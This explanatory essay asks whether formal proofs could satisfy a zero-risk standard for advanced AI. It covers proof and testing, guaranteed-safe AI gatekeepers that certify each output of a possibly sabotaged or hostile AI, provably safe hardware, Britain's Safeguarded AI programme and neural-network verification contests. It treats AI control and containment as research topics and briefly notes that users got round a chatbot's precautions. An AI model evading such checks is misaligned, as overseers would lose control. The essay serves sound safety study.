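# Whether mathematical proofs of AI safety could satisfy a zero-risk standard

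## What a zero-risk standard asks and what a proof gives

A zero-risk standard is a rule that allows a technology only if it carries no risk of a stated harm. Risk means the probability that the harm happens, for a given use over a given period. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, the harm is usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over human affairs. Some people want governments to bar advanced AI until its developers show that it carries no such risk, and some researchers propose to show this with a mathematical proof. Whether a proof could satisfy the standard depends on what its supporters mean by "no risk", and they can mean at least four things.

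Under *literal zero*, the probability of the harm must be exactly 0. A parent who applied this standard to drowning would never let a child swim.

A *no-finding rule* bans a product once someone finds that it causes the harm, however small the risk. The Delaney Clause in American food law, for example, bans additives found to cause cancer. A school canteen follows such a rule if it permanently drops a snack after one confirmed allergic reaction but keeps selling snacks that nobody has investigated.

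A *proof-of-property rule* requires the maker to prove a listed property and someone to check the proof. For example, a car ferry has such a rule if it admits a van only after a clerk adds the height of the roof box to the height of the van and finds that the total is less than the deck's clearance. The rule covers only height, so the clerk does not check the brakes.

*Practical elimination*, a term from nuclear safety, requires that the harm be either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. For example, a household can make an indoor petrol fire impossible by keeping no petrol in the house, and it may still accept a gas boiler because long experience indicates that explosions are extremely rare.

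Literal zero and practical elimination concern what will happen in the world, while a no-finding rule concerns what people have discovered so far. Only the proof-of-property rule is about a proof, which is why the difference between a proof and a fact about the world matters so much to the other three.

### Proof and testing

A mathematical proof derives a statement from other statements by steps that cannot lead from true statements to a false one. For example, it can be proved that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. This proof covers every pair of even numbers, whereas checking pairs one by one would always leave some unchecked, even after a million.

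A formal proof is written in an artificial language with rules exact enough that a program, called a proof checker, can check every step. The checker's kernel is the small core that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used systems. Most proofs in mathematics journals are not formal. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise pointed out that people wrote good proofs for thousands of years before logicians invented formal ones. He added that a mathematician may still prove one case and remark that the rest follow by symmetry, and that he knew of no formal system that allowed this in general. The advantage of a formal proof is that checking it doesn't depend on a human reader's attention, which matters for software because proofs about software are long and very tedious.

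Formal verification applies this to machines. Engineers write a mathematical description of a system and a property they want it to have, and then prove, with a program checking the logic, that the system so described has the property. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, a paper on the software of artificial organs, put the contrast with testing plainly: a test suite shows whether the software worked in the cases the engineers thought of running, and a proof covers every execution that the specification admits. Some of these researchers work for Runtime Verification, a company in the business of such proofs, so their enthusiasm needs a small discount. Their examples are good ones all the same. Proof replaced unit testing for the software of the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, and its developers report no faults since the line opened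 in October 1998. Before NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1, formal analysis turned up five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed. (Faults of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight, so the analysis had not removed the problem.)

Testers try some cases and infer the rest because there are too many to try them all. A device with two settings, each a 32-bit number, has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a rig that tried a million every second would need more than 580,000 years to test them all. If the software fails on a fraction p of cases, then n randomly chosen tests will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A million clean tests therefore give 95% confidence that p is below roughly three in a million, but only if the cases met in use resemble those tested.

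Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, challenge that last condition most strongly. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and a safety record from before the change is then no longer strong evidence. Attackers also look for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1985 that, apart from a few unimportant cases, "no feasible collection of correct runs conclusively verifies that a program is correct", whereas one can finish debugging a proof (McCarthy, 1985).

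### The "if" in every proof

A proof covers every case, but only every case within its assumptions. Each theorem has the form

if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then S.

The proof about even numbers assumes the ordinary rules of arithmetic, which nobody worries about, but a proof about a machine also relies on claims about the machine. If one of these claims is false, the theorem is still true, but it no longer gives any reason to believe S. Barwise observed that in applied mathematics there is "usually no way to prove" the "if" half in the mathematician's sense, so people have to check it by observation.

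A simple example is an infusion pump for patient-controlled pain relief, which delivers medicine at a set rate and gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. Suppose a doctor sets a limit L of 10 mg for a session. The software keeps a running total T, which starts at 0. When the patient requests a dose d, the software checks whether T + d is at most L. If so, it adds d to T and commands the motor to deliver d; if not, it refuses. A patient who asks for 4 mg three times gets two doses, because the third would bring the total to 12 mg.

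The claim to prove is that T never exceeds L. At the start T is 0, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds before some request. If the software refuses the request, T does not change. If it grants the dose, the new total is T + d, which the check has just found to be no more than L. So the claim holds after every request, whatever the number, order and size of the requests. No amount of testing could establish this. The full theorem is that if L is not negative, T starts at 0, no other code changes T, the computer adds and compares correctly, and the motor receives commands only through this check, then the software never commands more than L in a session.

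*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a more complex version of this. Its controller is a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. The proof again relies on a step that can be repeated indefinitely: if the concentration is under the ceiling, and each new dose can add no more than the room left beneath it, then the concentration stays under the ceiling through any number of doses. The assumptions are more demanding. The patient's body must behave like one well-mixed container that clears the drug at a rate proportional to the concentration, the patient must be between 18 and 89 years old and weigh between 50 and 100 kg, and enough time must pass between doses for the last one to reach its peak. The total in the theorem also includes only the doses that the controller gives,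 so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose.

### What the pump's theorem leaves out

The simple pump's theorem is about a number L and a series of commands, so a patient can be harmed even though the theorem is true.

The limit may be wrong. L comes from a doctor or from a drug library, a table of safe doses loaded into the pump, and the proof works equally well for 10 mg and for 1,000. The limit can also be right while the rule that uses it is wrong. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) examined a detailed public specification for a pain-relief pump, written at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before granting an extra dose, the pump had to add up what it had delivered over a past window of some hours. Early in a session, that window included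 time before the pump was running, which left room for several extra doses. As the window moved on, the slow baseline flow replaced the empty time and the total rose past the maximum, but no requirement told the pump to cut the baseline flow. The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left this requirement out by mistake, and a proof that code matched the specification would not have caught the error.

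The theorem covers only what the software commands, so it doesn't rule out a stuck valve giving the patient a different dose. Fierce Biotech's *Fresenius Kabi faces another Class I recall of Ivenix infusion pump* reported a case in which valve pins could stop moving properly. That fault set off an alarm and halted the infusion, which is dangerous for a patient on life-sustaining drugs but does not cause an overdose. A valve stuck open could cause one.

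The chip may fail. Suppose the stored total is 8, which is 1000 in binary, and a fault flips the first digit. The total is now 0, so the software will grant another 10 mg, and the patient ends up with 18 mg even though T has never gone above 10. Simpler faults can also cause harm. A 2026 FDA recall notice, *Infusion Pump Correction*, described pumps whose touchscreen cable came loose after a fall, which made the screen register random touches. The manufacturer had reported two serious injuries. The theorem would hold for any sequence of requests, including those made by random touches, but it would not protect the patient if a random touch raised L.

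Finally, the checker may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. In the vancomycin proof, Rocq accepts one key fact about the neural network from a separate solver without checking it, and Sirman and colleagues warn that a bug in the solver could invalidate the result. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) listed the checker among the things that can go wrong, along with the machine, its manual, the compiler and the specification. He was not very worried about the checker, because it is a single program that merits a great deal of human scrutiny, and he thought its bugs were unlikely to make it accept proofs it should reject.

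Harm can also come from something the property doesn't cover. For example, a pump that never delivers anything satisfies the theorem. According to another FDA notice from 2026, Fresenius Kabi recalled version 5.10.2 of its pump software that year because it could report a false battery reading and shut the pump down unless somebody plugged it in. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* had reported that hospitals had to install this version to fix earlier faults.

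How much of a real pump's safety fits into theorems? Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, took the FDA's own reference model of a pain-relief pump, translated it by hand into a form that a verification tool could handle, proved safety properties of it, generated code from the result and ran the code on a real pump. They had to write the connecting code by hand, and they checked the finished program against the model by testing. On a later poster, Kim and colleagues (2012) sorted the FDA's 97 safety requirements:

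| Requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| Formalised and verified in the model | 20 |
| Possible to formalise, but the model lacked the detail to verify them | 23 |
| Not possible to formalise, but open to checking on the finished pump | 31 |
| Not possible to formalise, because vague or about the pump's surroundings | 23 |

About a fifth of the items on the list were proved. One of the vague items is that flow discontinuity at low flows "should be minimal", which can't be proved until someone defines "minimal". These figures come from one early project. Better models would move some of the 23 into the proved group, but the last row would shrink more slowly.

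### From a pump to an AI

An argument from proof to safety for an advanced AI has the same structure with larger parts. In the family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed-safe AI, the proof holds relative to a mathematical model of the world, and they state this openly. Written out, the argument is a chain:

1. The proof is correct.
2. The machine that runs the AI matches its mathematical description.
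3. The world matches the model used in the proof.
4. The specification covers every catastrophe.

Therefore no catastrophe occurs.

The chance that all four links hold is no greater than the chance that the weakest one does. If there is one chance in a million that the proof is wrong and one in ten that the world model omits something fatal, the argument can support at most nine-in-ten confidence in its conclusion, and a better proof checker will not raise that figure. If a link fails, the proof is no longer a reason for confidence, but a catastrophe won't necessarily follow. The pump with the wrong limit, for example, may never have a patient who asks for too much.

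### Einstein, Fetzer and the reply

In his lecture *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1921) argued that mathematical statements lose their certainty once they make claims about real things: "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". No one can work out how a steel rule behaves from the axioms about points and lines alone. That also requires the claim that solid bodies can be arranged as Euclid's figures can, and geometry then becomes a natural science based on experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone, quote the remark in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on their book's website, to explain why they do not ask for a proof. They think one is probably impossible even in principle, and they object to an extreme danger, not a small remaining risk.

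The philosopher James Fetzer applied the point to software in his 1988 article *Program verification: the very idea*, which distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A running program causes physical events, and people learn what physical things do by experience. Fetzer concluded that complete reliability from verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that he had attacked a straw man. They said nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and many technical papers had carefully stated the limits. Other defenders, whom Barwise quotes, described the aim as highly accurate prediction of what running programs will do. On these accounts, verification had only ever claimed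 a conditional result.

Fetzer replied that the supposed straw man was a real position, held by Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise repeated the sentence in his own account of the dispute, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that it left out Hoare's condition that the program be executed "in any given environment". Barwise admitted the omission but didn't concede Dudley's point, because "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

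Fetzer was right that a theorem alone cannot establish how a physical machine will behave, and his opponents did not really deny it. He was wrong if he thought this was unique to programs, because it is equally true of bridges and satellite orbits. The real difficulty is the machine's surroundings, as McCarthy's example of a program that controls landings at an airport shows. Whether the program clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway is a purely mathematical question, but safe landings also depend on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of planes that are not using the system. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, and that engineers typically had good reasons to trust them. He was much more pessimistic about models of the surroundings and the users, and called modelling a computer, or the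 solar system, "a piece of cake" by comparison.

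## How a guaranteed-safe AI system is meant to work

If a machine's surroundings are the hardest thing to model, proving a powerful AI safe requires a model of those surroundings that other people can inspect. Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of designs built around this need. The designs rely on three parts, so that nobody has to trust the AI itself. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

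### One decision on a power grid

Electricity grids are a common example. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) points out that grid operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare power stations running and let renewable energy go to waste. An AI could run a grid with smaller safety margins, but operators have good reason not to give it control. Dalrymple proposes turning the operators' rules into formulas, for example that voltage never falls below a set level or that the grid always has a set number of minutes of backup power, and requiring the AI to prove that its actions satisfy them.

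Suppose an island has a wind farm, a gas plant and a battery. Demand peaks at 100 megawatts (MW), and the islanders' specification is that the battery must end every hour with at least 50 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to supply everyone for 30 minutes at that peak. The world model for the next hour is that demand will be between 80 and 100 MW, the wind farm will produce between 20 and 50 MW, the gas plant will produce whatever the controller sets, up to 80 MW, and the battery will cover any gap. The battery now holds 90 MWh.

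The AI, which its developers trained to save fuel, proposes running the gas plant at 30 MW. The verifier checks this plan against the worst case that the world model allows, with 100 MW of demand and 20 MW of wind. The battery would then have to supply 50 MW, using 50 MWh in the hour and leaving 40, which is too little, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI then proposes 45 MW of gas. The battery would now lose at most 35 MWh and keep at least 55, so the verifier issues a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. The command goes to the plant only after the certificate passes that check.

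The sum is the same whatever the AI's reason for choosing 45, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands or one that somebody has sabotaged. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI limited the channels through which it could act, whereas here the barrier is a proof about each output. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that work on computer systems. It models the AI as a procedure that may return any action, and the proof has to show that the software between the agent and the outside world enforces the safety rules in every case.

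Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing the things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The island's model does this by giving a range for demand, as it does for wind, instead of predicting when people will use electricity.

If the AI cannot produce an acceptable proposal in time, a backup controller takes over. Switching everything off would not help here, just as disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The island's backup could run the gas plant at 80 MW. In the model's worst case, the battery then loses no charge, and even with no wind at all it ends the hour with 70 MWh, but this burns a lot of gas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, describes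 the same trade-off, in which the backup performs worse but satisfies the specification in a wider variety of situations.

The backup also covers cases where the world model is wrong. Operators compare sensor readings with what the model allows and switch to the backup when the two disagree. Suppose demand is at its peak and wind power, already down to 20 MW, drops to zero halfway through the hour. With 45 MW of gas throughout, the battery would end the hour at 45 MWh, which breaks the rule. If the monitor detects the drop at once and the backup takes over, the battery ends at 62.5 MWh. This only works when the fault shows up in the readings and leaves enough time to act, conditions that are easier to meet for wind than for, say, an engineered virus.

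Engineers can prove before deployment that a controller will behave acceptably in every state it could reach, or they can check each decision as it is made, which is easier when there are very many possible states. They can also authorise the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof simpler, because less can happen in that time.

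### Safe outputs that the gate turns away

A *gatekeeper* is a component that lets an AI's output through only after this kind of check. It will refuse some outputs that would have done no harm. For example, the AI's first proposal would have been fine if wind power had stayed at 45 MW for the whole hour. Better forecasts would reduce these unnecessary refusals.

When the outputs are computer programs, a gatekeeper that blocks every dangerous program will also block some safe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and let all the others through, where "dangerous" depends on what a program does when it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a related result in its title. A gatekeeper is still possible because checking a finished proof is routine, even though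 finding out whether an arbitrary program is dangerous may be impossible. The gatekeeper can require a proof of safety with each program and reject any program that lacks one. Some safe programs will be rejected because nobody can find a proof for them.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system has three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
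2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, erring where feasible on the side of including too much.

The third condition is by far the most demanding, but the first matters most for a zero-risk standard, as the formal definition shows. The AI's policy, π, is the rule that chooses its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification, ψ, gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the island's battery is below 50 MWh at the end of at least one hour. The verifier, V, computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies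 if the result, V(π, m), falls in a permissible set.

People, not the mathematics, choose the permissible set. They could permit every probability up to one in 10,000, or only 0. Dalrymple and colleagues ask developers to meet a bound that society sets, which could be zero but need not be. They describe a *societal risk curve*, which fixes how many harmful events of a given size a society will accept per year. In his article on blackouts, Dalrymple cites nuclear power for comparison, where standards often require a system to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. If the islanders adopted that figure for their reserve and divided it evenly among the 8,760 hours of a year, the bound for each hour would be about one in 88 million.

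There is also a choice about what the number measures. In the founding document, Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count, so even a limit of zero would ban only added risk and leave people exposed to the dangers they already face.

Writing everything down helps even people who doubt the proofs. A regulator could object that the island's wind farm produced nothing on several nights last winter, so the range for wind should start at zero. The controller would then have to run at least 60 MW of gas instead of 40. The developer and the regulator would be arguing about one number whose effect on gas use is known. Dalrymple and colleagues hope rival countries could similarly check each other's certificates without trusting each other, much as verification made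 several nuclear treaties possible.

### The ladders

Engineers can build each of the three parts with more or less rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
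| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, with tests against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests under randomly varied conditions |
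| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that an AI assembles from parts that people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
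| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The top level of the world-model ladder uses no model of the world, so a guarantee there must hold whatever the world is like, and few useful guarantees do. The infusion pump's theorem comes close, because "the software never commands more than L" is about commands and holds whatever happens in the patient's body. A rule about deaths or blackouts needs a model of the world in which they can occur. The highest level available for such rules is level 4, where someone proves that the model is a simplification of physics that never omits anything physics allows.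 Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious and expect the amount of computation to be the main obstacle. They also expect engineers to mix levels, with strict models for sensors and looser ones for society.

Nobody knows how to write a specification at level 7. The paper's nearer-term examples are at much lower levels, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A proof of either of these limited properties would satisfy a proof-of-property rule that listed it.

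Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees start at level 8 for the verifier. At level 9, the true probability of failure is no higher than the verifier's figure. This level includes formal proofs that the probability is 0, which they qualify in brackets as "relative to the world model". They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people don't have to read a long proof if they understand the few hundred lines of the program that checks it.

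A certificate can show zero risk only for the conditions its model covers. The island's certificate for 45 MW of gas is at level 9, and its probability of failure is exactly 0 because no combination of wind and demand within the model's ranges leaves the battery short. That figure is correct for the model, but if a storm outside those ranges shuts down the turbines for the whole hour while demand is at its peak, the battery loses 55 MWh and ends at 35 MWh, which is below the required reserve.

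A better world model would include a small probability of such a storm, and the verifier's figure would then be slightly above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that a world model should include uncertainty about whether it is correct, and that the guarantee should be weaker the more likely the model is to be wrong at each step. A developer who followed this advice could rarely report a risk of zero, and a reported zero would often mean that the developer had left something out.

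### Proof built into the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had already made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They assume that superhuman AI will exist and that some of it will be hostile or will work for hostile people. On that assumption, training an AI to behave well is not enough, because someone else can train another one to behave badly. They want safety built into everything an AI would need to cause harm.

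Tegmark and Omohundro's basic unit is *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and the computer runs the program only after checking that the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro add *provably compliant hardware*, which can run only programs with valid proofs. They compare its restrictions to laws of nature, in that a program on such a chip could no more break the specification than a machine could run forever without energy. *Provable contracts* would extend the principle to physical actions, so a drone or a laboratory machine would act only after secure hardware had checked that the action met its rules. Further contracts would govern who may change the rules.

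Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the approach with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified AI programs, and chip factories would sell processors only after provable safety checks. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would need proofs too. The attackers would have to get past all these barriers. Because the scheme would need nearly every maker of powerful equipment in the world to take part, Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard.

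Hardware is the difficult part, because somebody can heat, cut or rewire a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro want to start with simple devices whose good behaviour follows from physics, such as sensors, memory and locks, and combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of their components. Devices would detect tampering and erase their secret keys in response. Much of this was still unsolved in 2023, when they asked other researchers to develop a formal framework for compliant hardware, work out how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical description, and create provable models of tamper detection. They also conceded that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device.

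They expect that the software finally in use will generally not be a neural network, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept any kind of AI behind the gate. Neural networks would do the learning, and other tools would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code that is well suited to proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2023) described how his group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. He acknowledged that this was a toy example, far simpler than a language model.

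Tegmark and Omohundro argue in their 2023 paper that proof is, in the words of its subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Their argument rests on the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

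If a finite machine with a complete mathematical description can't reach a state that breaks the rule, a proof of this exists, because a list of all the states it can reach would serve as one. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 128 billion possible states, so the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. A team that fails to find a proof doesn't know whether the system is unsafe or the search was too hard. Fetzer's point about programs also applies here, since the physical machine may not match its description.

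Tegmark and Omohundro do not consistently separate two claims: that only proof can *guarantee* control, and that proof is probably the only way to *avoid* catastrophe. The first is nearly true by definition if a guarantee has to be absolute. The second doesn't follow from it, because a system without a proof can still turn out to be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out safe from one in which people have very high confidence that it is, and they want the confidence. That is reasonable, but it supports an argument about how much unproved risk to accept and leaves open whether safety is possible without proof.

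In his talk, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, which sounds like a demand for zero risk. He then proposed a milder legal rule, a ban on AGI that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to the law against selling a drug with no figures on how many people will suffer bad side effects. Regulators approve many drugs that have side effects, so a similar law for AGI would require developers to know the size of the risk and show that it was small enough.

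### Britain's attempt to build a gatekeeper

The main public programme to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to give much of the work to the most powerful AI models available. Some would build the world model and the specification with human experts, who would audit both. Others would search for proofs, and a further training process would produce a controller whose behaviour was easy to verify. The plan accepted verifiers from level 7 upwards, one level below where Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees start.

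He also had a political aim. He argued that companies and governments would have an interest in agreeing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, if they believed this could make it safe within 15 years and earn them more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. A gatekeeper running in one valuable setting, such as a power grid, would help to persuade them. ARIA funded groups working on such settings. *SAGEflex*, from the University of Oxford's ZERO Institute, describes one project, which coordinates small devices at the edges of the electricity grid, and explains that the industry had not adopted AI for this job because it lacked safety guarantees.

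ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part of the plan through an £18 million grant to one organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but cancelled the grant that November. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant would have paid for.

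ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, although the first round continued to its scheduled end. The original aim was to show a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. People have less reason to accept a gatekeeper when they can already use the AI without one.

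Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has "become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient through verified software, verified hardware and better-protected infrastructure. The £18 million went into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme aims to help people audit these.

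ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and international agreement looked unlikely, so it is not evidence that a gatekeeper cannot work. But the programme dropped its planned demonstrations on physical systems before reaching the stage that would have tested the idea properly. Its current projects are closer to established formal verification. On the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate team then attacks each verified system, because a real attacker may violate those assumptions.

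## Proofs about the AI itself: trained networks and provable alignment

When no gatekeeper checks each of an AI's outputs, a guarantee has to concern the AI itself. Some researchers prove facts about the outputs of trained networks. Others work on *provable alignment*, proving that an AI with certain aims or a certain decision rule will act safely towards people under stated assumptions. The proofs about trained networks apply to real systems, though mostly small ones, and rarely cover anything as broad as safety. Provable alignment does address safety, but the AIs it describes are mostly theoretical.

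### Pushing bounds through a network

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and passes it through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since every step is arithmetic, a claim about the network's output is a mathematical claim.

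The usual claim is *local robustness*. A researcher picks an input x, a small distance ε and a set S of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x′) is in S for every x′ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most ε,

where f is the network. If x is a photo of a stop sign, S might contain only the answer "stop sign", and ε might be 1/255 of the brightness range, a change that nobody would notice. The number of altered photos is far too large for testing.

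A very small network shows how the proofs work. It has one input x, which lies between 4 and 6, and two ReLU neurons, a = max(0, x − 3) and b = max(0, x − 5). The output is y = a − b, and the claim is that y always exceeds 0.5. The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step. It finds that a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. The proof fails because 0 is below 0.5. The claim is still true. The output could reach 0 only if a were at its lowest while b was at its highest, but a is lowest when x is 4 and b is highest when x is 6.

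Better methods keep track of how the neurons depend on the input. Between 4 and 6, a always equals x − 3, and b never rises above the straight line (x − 4)/2. So y is at least (x − 3) − (x − 4)/2 = x/2 − 1, which is never below 1, and this proves the claim. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general principle, abstract interpretation, which replaces each operation of the network with an operation on simple geometric shapes so that the resulting shape always contains every true output. If the whole shape lies inside S, the network has the property. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive, because the network may lack the property or the shape may be too loose.

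When the shape is too loose, the tools split the problem into cases. In the example, they would treat x below 5, where b is off, separately from x above 5, where b is on. Within each case, the network is a straight-line formula. This always works in the end, but n neurons that could be on or off give up to 2ⁿ cases, and for 300 neurons that is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good bounds let a tool discard most cases early. A larger ε can add cases, because it lets more neurons go either way. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network as networks grow.

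### The 2026 verification contest

Neural network verification tools have competed every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, settled 3,108.

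These are good results, but the contestants helped choose the problems. Teams proposed many of them, and a benchmark entered the main track if at least half the participants voted for it. Still, there has been progress, as one long-standing set of problems shows. It concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and the properties to be proved are rules about its advice over whole ranges of flight conditions. Proof attempts originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per proof.

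The networks in the contest are tiny next to the AI systems that people worry about, as the table shows.

| Network | Parameters | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice obey fixed rules over ranges of flight conditions? |
| Vision transformers in the 2026 contest | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive a change of 1/255 in every pixel? |
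| GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 | 124 million | Does one internal component keep its behaviour under minute changes to the input? |
| VGGNet-16, the contest's largest network | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to one pixel, or several, or all? |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 175 billion | Out of reach |

Developers of the leading models no longer say how many parameters (the numbers set during training) their models have, but GPT-3, which is six years old, has over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the contest. Bounds are also harder to compute for language models because they are transformers, which use components called attention heads to determine which earlier words matter for the next one. The contest's two vision transformers have two or three layers each. Their designers shrank them and replaced one standard component to make verification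 feasible, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

One set of problems in the contest concerns language. The properties to be proved include that the network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, however they phrase the question. But the network has only about 4,000 parameters. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers. If the language model turns an unusual phrasing into numbers outside the region that the proof covers, the guarantee doesn't apply to that phrasing.

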